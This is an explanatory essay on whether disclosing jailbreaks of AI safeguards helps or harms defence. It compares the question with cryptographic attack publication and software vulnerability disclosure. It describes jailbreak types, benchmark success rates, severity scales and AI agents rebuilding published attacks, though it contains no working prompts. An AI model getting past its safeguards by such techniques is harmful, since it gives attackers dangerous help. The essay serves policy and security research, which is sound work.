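# Does publishing attacks on AI safeguards strengthen or weaken them?

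## What is published when someone publishes an attack, and how could it help?

Companies that build large AI models fit them with safeguards, measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help with, say, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Since chatbots reached the public, researchers and hobbyists have found ways around these safeguards, and many have published them. Other fields have already debated whether to publish attacks. Cryptographers have long held that open attacks make a system stronger, and in software security, researchers and vendors fought for years over how much to tell the public about a flaw, and when. Whether their answers hold for AI models depends a good deal on what exactly a researcher publishes. "Publishing an attack" can mean anything from reporting in a single sentence that someone broke a model to releasing a block of text that a stranger can paste into a chat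 window.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A deployed model usually has several safeguards at once. One example is Claude Fable 5, which the developer Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). It also ran safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful, and it analysed usage afterwards for patterns of misuse (monitoring). Developers can also limit access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers that model, which is highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted.

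Each of these safeguards fails some of the time. Developers combine them, hoping that an attacker who gets past one will run into the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found developers adopting this approach across training, deployment and later monitoring.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in how well they work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests for harmful material and to about 19% of the same requests when a jailbreak was added. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one, possibly because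 they had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks also vary in how many forbidden requests they work for. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow one works for a single request or a handful. Recent models can still be vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. Hayum reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of red-teaming (attacking the model with its owner's consent).

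Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, because of how it tunes its classifiers. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and accepts the resulting false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). A minor jailbreak bypasses the safeguard only for requests within this margin, so the answer the attacker gets is probably harmless.

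News that someone has jailbroken a model is little guide to the danger, so developers have begun to draw up severity scales. On a draft scale that Anthropic worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a jailbreak scores higher the more uplift it gives (what an attacker can do with it beyond what existing tools already allowed), the broader it is, the less effort it takes to use, and the more easily an attacker can get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for that last criterion, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication therefore raises a jailbreak's severity on this scale even though the model and the technique haven't changed, unless the jailbreak gives no uplift, in which case it stays at the bottom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind,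 has since proposed a similar rating system, as *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November.

### Four things a researcher can release

The least a researcher can release is the fact that an attack exists. Hayum's report about GPT-5.5 gives the target, the time the attack took and the kind of jailbreak, but not the method. Policymakers and customers learn that the safeguards have a weakness. Attackers learn that a search for it would succeed, which helps them, though probably not much when most people in the field already assume that every model has weaknesses.

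The next thing that can be published is the general idea of the attack, meaning the kind of weakness it uses and why it works. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, does this. It names the broad framings that got past models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but withholds the exact wording, on the grounds that precise templates could help attackers without helping research as much. Other researchers can request the full material.

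If working code is published too, other researchers can check whether the attack does what its inventors claim and try it on models the inventors never tested. Anyone else can also run it. Withholding the code seems to achieve less than it once did, because a detailed paper now gives AI agents much of what they need to rebuild an attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone, in about 28 minutes each on average. On five attacks that they had agents rebuild both with and without the original code, access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%.

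Finally, there are ready-made prompts, which take no skill to use. Researchers publish these in bulk so that they can compare models on the same tests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen such collections, all designed to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. Several contained working malware or attack templates with reported success rates above 60%, and none documented a takedown policy. A single prompt is also the easiest thing for a developer to recognise and block, so it may stop working sooner than the idea behind it or the code that generates new prompts.

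For their own benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish the broad categories of attack, the scoring rules and the pooled results. They withhold the prompts, the templates, the code and the identity of the particular attacks they used, though authorised auditors can see all of it under controlled conditions. To decide what to release, they ask whether a piece of information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources someone needs to exploit it. Because nobody can take back a publication, they weigh the worst realistic harm of each release rather than the typical harm.

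Another reason to keep test prompts secret is that developers can train on public ones, and a model may then pass the test without being any more robust in general. For the same reason, publishing attacks may improve models only against the published examples. But secrecy also means that most outsiders have to take the results on trust.

### At once, later or never

Publishing an attack involves separate choices about what to release and when. Software security has settled names for the options, and most writers on AI use them.

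Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, sets out the case for it in *Disclosure Choices*. Customers learn how bad the flaw is, can demand action from the vendor, and can protect themselves in the meantime. Other researchers can reproduce the finding. The case against full disclosure is that attackers get the details before the flaw is fixed.

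Part of that argument applies poorly to jailbreaks. Someone who learns that a program on their computer has a security flaw can switch the program off. With a jailbreak, the person using the model is the attacker, and the people at risk are the attacker's targets, who may never have used the model and can do little with the information. The point about pressure on the vendor applies better.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the reporter and vendor negotiating the timetable, sometimes through a third party. For software, *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) puts the usual limit at 90 days, with CERT/CC's own default at 45. Coordinated disclosure works mainly because the deadline gives the developer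 a reason to fix the flaw before the details come out. Governments have come to support this approach. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere issued a joint guide, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

Under permanent secrecy, the public never learns of the flaw, even after it is fixed. This is meant to keep attackers from learning of it too, and vendors like to avoid the bad press. CERT/CC observes that data on how well this works are hard to get, since the flaws are hidden by definition. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that some AI developers in practice impose permanent secrecy through non-disclosure agreements in their bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws).

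The two choices can be combined in any way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or the embargo has run out. *ADVERSA* came out without notice to the developers because the framings it describes were already widely known. It was published without waiting for a fix, as in full disclosure, but without the details. People arguing about whether "disclosure" is good or bad can easily misunderstand each other if one side is picturing a general description published after a fix and the other a working prompt published on the first day.

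### When knowledge helps defence more than offence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that any publication that bears on misuse may help both attackers and defenders. They break the balance between the two down into factors that can be used to think about whether to publish.

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on what has been called counterfactual possession, meaning whether they already have the knowledge or would soon discover it independently. Attackers in that position gain little from publication. It also depends on their ability to absorb and apply what they read. Publication therefore matters most for attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who could not find the attack themselves but can use it once someone else has found it. The form of release affects how many attackers fall in this zone. A general idea helps only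 people who can turn it into a working attack, whereas nearly anyone can use a ready-made prompt. Agents that rebuild attacks from papers, like those of Fang and colleagues, let people use attacks they could not have coded themselves.

For defenders, one factor is how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. With a jailbreak this is less simple than it sounds. Plenty of outsiders may study the weakness and propose remedies, but if the model runs on its developer's own servers, only the developer can install one. (Defenders have a counterfactual too. If the developer's own red team already knows the attack, publication tells the developer nothing, though it may still tell its competitors something.)

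Another question is whether a good solution exists at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, while Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks in general. Both can be true, and the answer depends largely on whether a solution means fixing the particular jailbreak or the weakness underneath it.

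The last factor is how hard it is to get a fix to everyone who needs it. A developer that runs its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is better than most software vendors manage. The maker of an open-weight model cannot update or recall the copies people have downloaded, so a jailbreak for that model may keep working as long as anyone has a copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that although disclosing software flaws often favours defence, nobody can assume the same of AI research. People in AI had been borrowing both concepts and conclusions from the older debate about software flaws. But a software vendor can usually write a patch and send it out over the internet, and many harms from AI can't be fixed that way. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, just after OpenAI had spent most of 2019 withholding the full version of its text generator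 GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If someone uses a text generator to write a fake article, no patch can stop readers from believing it. A jailbreak for a model on a company's servers looks more like a software flaw, because the company can respond to it. The resemblance is much weaker for an open-weight model. The warning therefore applies more strongly to open-weight models, but it doesn't show that publication is harmful in either case.

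### An illustration with numbers

Some of these factors fit into a simple sum. What follows is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate of anything.

The exposure window of a flaw is the time during which attackers can use it because it is not yet fixed. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak at once opens a window of *a* days, after which the developer has fixed it. Suppose that if the researcher stays silent the flaw lasts longer, *b* days, but does harm only if attackers have the attack anyway, which has probability *q*. This *q* is counterfactual possession written as a number. If a day of exposure does equal harm in both cases, publishing does less harm than silence when

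*a* < *q* × *b*.

Take *a* = 10 and *b* = 200.

| Chance *q* that attackers have the attack anyway | Expected exposure under silence | Exposure after publication | Less harm from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4 days | 10 days | silence |
| 5% | 10 days | 10 days | neither |
| 20% | 40 days | 10 days | publication |

Every row has the same researcher, flaw and developer. Two people who agree about everything except *q* can reach opposite conclusions, and *q* is hard to observe.

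The assumption of equal daily harm favors publication, because publishing may put the attack in many more hands. If that makes each day four times as harmful, the ten days do as much harm as forty would have, and the two options are equally harmful even at *q* = 20%.

By the same calculation, coordinated disclosure is appealing, but only if the developer acts quickly. If a private report gets the flaw fixed in ten days, people are exposed for those ten days only with probability *q*. At *q* = 20%, that is an expected two days of exposure, far better than either alternative. If the developer takes the whole of a 90-day embargo, the expected exposure at the same *q* is 18 days, which is worse than immediate publication.

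The sum counts only days of exposure to one flaw in one model, so it leaves out what defenders learn. A published attack might help another developer find the same weakness, or help the first developer build a more robust model next year. That benefit could be large or close to nothing, and it can't be estimated from *a*, *b* and *q*.

It also assumes that somebody eventually fixes the flaw. For an open-weight model, nobody may ever fix the copies already downloaded. Both windows then last as long as people use those copies, so *a* equals *b*. Because *q* is a probability and cannot exceed one, *a* cannot be smaller than *q* × *b*. Publishing such an attack therefore cannot reduce exposure, and the case for it has to rest on what defenders learn.

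## Why do cryptographers publish attacks, and has it worked?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in a French military journal. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that, under the rule that still carries his name, the users of a cipher system should not have to keep it secret and should come to no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. By the system he meant everything except the key, the short secret that the correspondents share. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote more bluntly that one should assume "the enemy knows the system being used".

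The reasoning is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Every phone or card of a given type contains the same design, so the design is only as secret as the least protected copy. Once someone has taken one copy apart, the manufacturer can restore secrecy only by designing a new cipher and replacing every device. A key belongs to one user or one conversation, so if it leaks, that user can pick another without affecting anyone else.

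Kerckhoffs told designers not to rely on secrecy, but he didn't tell them to publish their designs, let alone attacks on them. The reason to publish is that nobody can measure a cipher's strength directly, and its inventor is a poor judge of it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long pointed out that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves. Even a security proof shows only that breaking the cipher is at least as hard as solving some known problem, and doesn't establish how hard that problem is. So the main evidence that a cipher is strong is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. To provide that evidence, they need to see the design and report what they tried.

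Published attacks also teach later designers what to avoid. Hall and colleagues add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so withholding the paper doesn't remove the danger. They concede that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because people who think their design is hidden tend to build it less carefully.

### Open competitions

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals to replace DES, the government's standard cipher since 1977, whose 56-bit key had become too short. Entrants had to publish their whole design. Fifteen entries qualified, and because each team wanted to eliminate the others, the teams did much of the testing for free. When Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was presented at a conference in August 1998, cryptographers there immediately found weaknesses in it. In October 2000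 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) a year later.

Nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. Researchers keep attacking versions with fewer rounds of scrambling to see how much security margin is left. Some of these attacks now come from AI systems. Green (2026) reports in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that Anthropic published two results from its Claude Mythos model in July 2026. One improved on earlier attacks on reduced-round AES, and the other was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme still competing in a later NIST contest.

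The next competition began because of published attacks. In 2004 and 2005, Chinese cryptographers led by Wang Xiaoyun showed serious weaknesses in the most widely used hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file. NIST worried that the newer family, SHA-2, might have similar weaknesses, so it opened a contest in 2007. It received 64 entries and in October 2012 picked Keccak, which became SHA-3. SHA-2 has remained secure so far, so SHA-3 has mostly served as a backup.

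In 2016, NIST opened its third major contest, for public-key schemes that could withstand a quantum computer. It accepted 69 entries as complete, and in 2022 researchers broke two that had reached the late rounds.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum standardization process. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop, at the lowest of the proposed security levels. NIST announced its choices that July, and Rainbow wasn't among them.

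SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a shared key, lasted a few months longer. Its underlying idea dated from 2011, and on July 5, 2022 NIST kept it in the contest for another round. On July 30 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller practice version, which the attack did in about six minutes. The key step used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997 in work unrelated to cryptography.

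Researchers found both breaks before the schemes were widely used, which was the purpose of the contest. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on live web connections in 2019, but alongside a conventional scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both. If SIKE had been the only protection, fixing it later would not have protected traffic that had already been intercepted, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it after someone finds an attack.

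The timing is less reassuring, because Rainbow's design had been public for 17 years and SIKE's basic idea for 11 when attacks that could run on a laptop appeared, within months of NIST's decision. Publishing a design makes it possible for someone to find a flaw, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it quickly or that the first person to find it will tell anyone.

### Ciphers kept secret

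GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1, which its designers finished in 1987 and kept secret. An outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 the security researcher Marc Briceno recovered the full design from a phone. Within a year, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner had described how a single PC could find a call's key after a large one-time computation.

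Operators were slow to react. A stronger cipher with a published design, A5/3, was available from 2002, but few networks switched it on. In December 2009 Karsten Nohl, a German researcher, announced that he and a group of volunteers had done the advance computation and were sharing the results. The operators' trade body replied that eavesdropping this way was possible in theory but unlikely in practice. Four years later *The Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could already decode A5/1 traffic. Deutsche Telekom announced that same month that it was moving its German network to A5/3, 26 years after A5/1 was designed and 13 years after the first attack on it that a PC could run.

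The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that Philips, and later its spin-off NXP, sold from 1994. By 2008 there were more than a billion, used to open office doors and to pay fares in London and the Netherlands. The card's secret cipher had a key of only 48 bits. At the end of 2007 Nohl and Henryk Plötz reconstructed most of the cipher by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope. In March 2008 a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen showed that it could clone the cards.

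Transport for London started issuing cards with a different chip at the end of 2009. The Dutch system took longer, and in January 2011 the journalist Brenno de Winter showed that travellers could add credit to their cards with ready-made software and a cheap card reader. The operator began issuing cards with a new chip later that year. The old card remained in use for other purposes. In 2024 researchers disclosed an attack, based partly on the card's old weaknesses, that could open a brand of hotel lock fitted to about three million doors.

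TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, ports and power companies use in much of the world. Its ciphers stayed secret the longest. The European standards body ETSI published the standard in 1995 but gave the ciphers only to manufacturers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio it had bought and found that one, TEA1, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, so a laptop could try every possible key in about a minute. ETSI had wanted a cipher weak enough to satisfy export controls. Midnight Blue reported the weakness to the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and withheld it from the public until July 2023. In November 2023 ETSI agreed to publish all the TETRA ciphers.

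Secrecy probably kept amateurs out of TETRA for 28 years, but it did much less against well-funded attackers. According to the Snowden documents, the NSA and its Australian counterpart collected TETRA traffic from Indonesian security forces in 2007, though it isn't known whether they used this weakness. Secrecy also hid the flaw from customers. A power company that could read the design would have seen the 32-bit key at once and could have refused to buy the system.

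These cases are a biased sample, because outsiders can't study ciphers that stay secret. Some secret designs are good. The NSA designed a cipher called Skipjack in the 1980s and declassified it in June 1998. Within months, outside cryptographers had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, which left little margin, but they had none on the full cipher. Few organisations have a staff of cryptographers like the NSA's, though, and the makers of phone, card and radio standards evidently didn't.

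### Two judges, two answers

NXP tried to stop the Radboud group from publishing its full account of the MIFARE Classic. The university had told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008 and planned to publish in October, which left about seven months to prepare. In July 2008 a court in Arnhem refused NXP an injunction. The judge gave great weight to the freedom to publish scientific results and to the public's interest in learning of serious defects in the chip, because people who know of a risk can act on it. The judge attributed NXP's losses to the production and sale of a flawed chip rather than to the article about it.

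Five years later some of the same people lost a similar case. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud, with Flavio Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, had analysed Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that stops a car from starting without its key. Volkswagen and other carmakers used the chip in many models. The researchers told the chip's maker about their findings in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper. Volkswagen learned of the findings only in May 2013, and sued together with Thales, which owned rights in the cipher.

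In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss of the High Court in London granted an interim injunction. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also considered how the researchers had obtained the cipher, which they had extracted from a Bulgarian-made programming tool for car keys. He thought the tool's makers had probably got it improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He also held it against the researchers that they refused to publish a version without the key details, which Volkswagen was willing to accept. The paper came out in August 2015, after a settlement, with one sentence removed.

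The judges differed most on who causes the harm. The Arnhem judge attributed it to the company that sold the chip, while the London judge thought a paper that helped car thieves would itself be a cause. The London judge's worry has some force, because owners can't update the chip in a car key, so a car could stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use. But the Bulgarian tool had been on sale since 2009, and a gang able to reverse-engineer its software could get the cipher without the paper. The injunction therefore mostly held back people who needed the paper to explain the cipher to them.

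### When the attack arrives before the replacement

Cryptographers have also published attacks on systems that millions of people were already using, and some of those people were harmed. The dates for two hash functions and for WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, show how much the time available to replace a vulnerable system varied.

| | First published weakness | Practical attack | Successor available | Retirement |
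| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004–2008 | 1995 | 2009 for new web certificates, 2014 in Windows |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2001 | 2017 in browsers, end of 2030 for the US government |
| WEP | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2010 for card payments |

A hash function is broken when someone can produce a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on a harmless file is also valid for a harmful file with the same fingerprint.

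Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a first weakness in 1993, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a worse one and advised people to replace MD5. Many didn't, since nobody could yet use the weakness to do any damage. Wang's group produced real collisions in 2004. In December 2008 an international team used a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They warned Microsoft and Mozilla before presenting the attack, but first made both sign non-disclosure agreements because they feared someone would go to court to stop the talk. They withheld the code and backdated the forged certificate so that it was useless. The company whose certificates they had exploited stopped using MD5 within hours.

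A Microsoft licensing service for business customers went on signing certificates with MD5 despite the published attacks. The makers of Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered on computers in Iran and elsewhere in 2012, used the service to pass off their malware as a genuine Windows update. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, analysed Flame and found that its makers had used a variant of the attack that nobody had published. They had their own cryptanalysts, probably a government's. The published papers may have helped them too, but nobody knows how much. The papers had certainly given Microsoft enough reason to drop MD5 before Flame appeared.

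Publication worked much better for SHA-1. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that finding a collision would take about 2<sup>69</sup> steps instead of the 2<sup>80</sup> its designers had intended, which was still more than almost anyone could compute. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in February 2017, using the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single graphics chip (GPU). The main browsers had started dropping SHA-1 certificates the month before, and Google waited 90 days before releasing the code. The industry therefore had 12 years' notice and used nearly all of it. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, points out that page 921 of the Brexit deal of December 2020 still required SHA-1 for the exchange of DNA profiles.

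With WEP there was hardly any notice. Jesse Walker of Intel described its weaknesses in October 2000, and a group at Berkeley did so independently a few months later. In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a way to recover the key itself from recorded traffic. Another team got the attack working within about a week and decided not to release its code. Withholding it made little difference, because other people released free tools the same month. A stopgap replacement, WPA, reached shops in 2003, and the full replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004. For well over a year, anyone with a laptop and the right wireless card could break into a network protected by WEP, while its owner had no standard replacement to install.

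Attack tools kept improving while the old equipment stayed in use. By 2007 researchers could recover a WEP key in under a minute. Criminals had been stealing card data from the American retailer TJX since 2005, after getting in through a store whose wireless network still used WEP. TJX said the theft involved over 45 million cards. The payment card industry did not ban WEP until mid-2010.

Silence probably wouldn't have protected WEP, since several groups found its flaws within a year. Full disclosure of a working attack still puts people at risk when they can't yet replace the broken system, but withholding the code for a few months would have done little for WEP users unless everyone else had withheld it too. With SHA-1, there was a long gap between the first warning and the first usable attack, and a successor was already available. Without both, attackers may be able to use a published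 attack before defenders can respond.

### Holding back in 2026

Cryptographers have mostly dealt with this by publishing early, while an attack is still theoretical. AI may be shortening the time they have. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum standards. Some of the recipients belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers that says it advises on how to disclose a break. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published two weeks later, found that the new attack would need a quantum computer and far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations to break the smallest standard versions. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

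The group also urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This extends the old argument for openness to attacks by AI models. If a powerful model attacks a cipher for a month without breaking it, that is evidence that the cipher is secure, but others can use that evidence only if someone reports the failure.

Even a two-week silence allowed about ten days of rumours that made the situation seem disastrous, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. She still concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

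On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they are not publishing their methods. They say the post-quantum standards are unaffected and there is no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support of the testing, though not of the secrecy. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published a day earlier, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

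Keeping the method secret departs from the usual practice of publishing an attack in full, and WEP is a fair argument for withholding it. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes years, and a published method would work against everyone who hasn't finished. But withholding the method may not hide where the weakness is. The NSA issued an urgent advisory on December 2. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that within a day, the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or badly weakened. If he is right, attackers now know where to look. Outside cryptographers still can't check how bad the weakness is or whether the proposed replacement avoids it.

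### What RSA-896 told the owners of 1024-bit keys

Anyone can check that an RSA key has been factored without learning how to repeat the attack. RSA, the public-key system that Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large primes whose product forms the public key. Posting one of those primes is enough to prove success. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such products, with cash prizes for factoring them. The prizes ended long ago, but people still use the numbers to measure how long a key has to be.

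On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 with almost no explanation. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported at the time that he had seemingly not used AI, but later accounts credit Cognition's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Weis broke the record again by factoring an 896-bit number with Claude, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Weis (2026) gives the number's two primes in *RSA-896*.

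The previous record, 829 bits in 2020, had taken about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to around 1,100 GPUs running at once. The work improved the engineering of a known method and involved no new mathematics.

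Since the method is known, it's possible to estimate what a 1024-bit key would cost. For a number *N*, the running time of the best public factoring method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>).

Going from 896 to 1024 bits multiplies the work by about 30, to roughly 900 GPU-years. Weis's 1,100 GPUs would need about ten months, and 10,000 would need about a month. These times are optimistic because one stage of the computation is hard to spread over many machines. Weis warned that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with GPUs in data centres. For the 2048-bit keys in normal use today, the same formula gives a factor of about 35 billion, in line with the estimate on *Is RSA broken?*, a site that tracks the record.

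None of this should have surprised the owners. *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (Campus Technology, 2007) already called 1024-bit keys the next hurdle, and NIST stopped allowing US agencies to sign with them after 2013. Yet the Brexit deal that required SHA-1 also required 1024-bit RSA, and email servers and old devices still use such keys. The public factoring records gave owners a price for breaking these keys, and that price is still falling. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that DeepMind's agents had cut the cost of both factoring the keys and forging signatures with them, though the methods could not break keys of 2048 bits or more. The owner of an email server can replace a 1024-bit key in an afternoon, but if the key is in a chip that nobody can update, the whole device has to be replaced.

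## What did disclosure do for ordinary software?

Most measurements of disclosure's effects come from ordinary software. Public databases record when thousands of flaws became known and when each was patched. People have also disclosed flaws in several different ways, so researchers can compare the outcomes.

The different ways of disclosing software flaws grew out of a long quarrel with vendors. In November 1988 the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet, and the US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding CERT/CC. Anyone who found a flaw could report it there. CERT/CC told the vendor and published a warning once a fix existed, which could take a very long time. People who had reported flaws came to suspect that vendors saw no reason to hurry over problems their customers had never heard of. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could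 post the full details of a flaw, often with code that exploited it. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called this practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for that year's worms.

The compromise was a deadline, and CERT/CC adopted one of 45 days in October 2000. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero, the team Google set up in July 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. It allows up to 14 more if a fix is about to ship, and since 2021 it has waited another 30 days before publishing details of a flaw fixed on time, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

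Google has made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days. If a vendor declines to fix a bug, the team publishes it immediately, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy.

### Do vendors fix flaws faster under pressure?

Public disclosure probably makes software vendors release patches faster. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors respond quickly when someone discloses a flaw immediately. Open-source projects patched faster than vendors of closed software, and large vendors were more responsive than small ones. In a 2010 journal article, four of the same researchers found that at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the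 flaw was already public.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted the group's raw figures from 2001 to 2003 on how long flaws stayed unpatched, and the curves went against the popular belief that publicity speeds vendors up. One possible explanation is that reporters keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Vendors would then patch privately reported flaws quickly whatever the effect of publicity. Arora and colleagues adjusted for how severe the flaws were, so their estimate is more trustworthy than the raw curves. But they could adjust only for recorded differences, and the people who chose to publish may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

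By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a deadline. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, and the other 95 became public without a patch. The proportion was nearly the same six years earlier, when vendors had missed the deadline for 66 of 1,585 flaws, according to Slashdot's *Google Project Zero*. This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the high success rate, because some vendors would have finished within 90 days anyway. The contrast with the decade when Google's researchers set no deadline is better evidence. Project Zero also found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years to reports about the same product. But many other things changed in those years, including the size of vendors' security teams and the spread of automatic updates.

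The team's most detailed figures, from a post by Schoen (2022), show that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

| Vendor | Flaws in 2019 | Average days to fix | Flaws in 2021 | Average days to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 61 | 71 | 11 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 85 | 16 | 76 |
| Google | 26 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
| Linux | 12 | 32 | 5 | 15 |
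| All others | 54 | 63 | 14 | 29 |
| Total | 199 | 67 | 63 | 52 |

With the 2019 mix of vendors and the 2021 times, the average still falls to about 53 days, so the team didn't get a lower average just by reporting more flaws to fast vendors. But about two thirds of that fall comes from the vendors grouped as "other", and Schoen concedes that the team may have looked at different products in that group in 2021. The 90-day deadline applied throughout, so introducing it can't have caused the fall.

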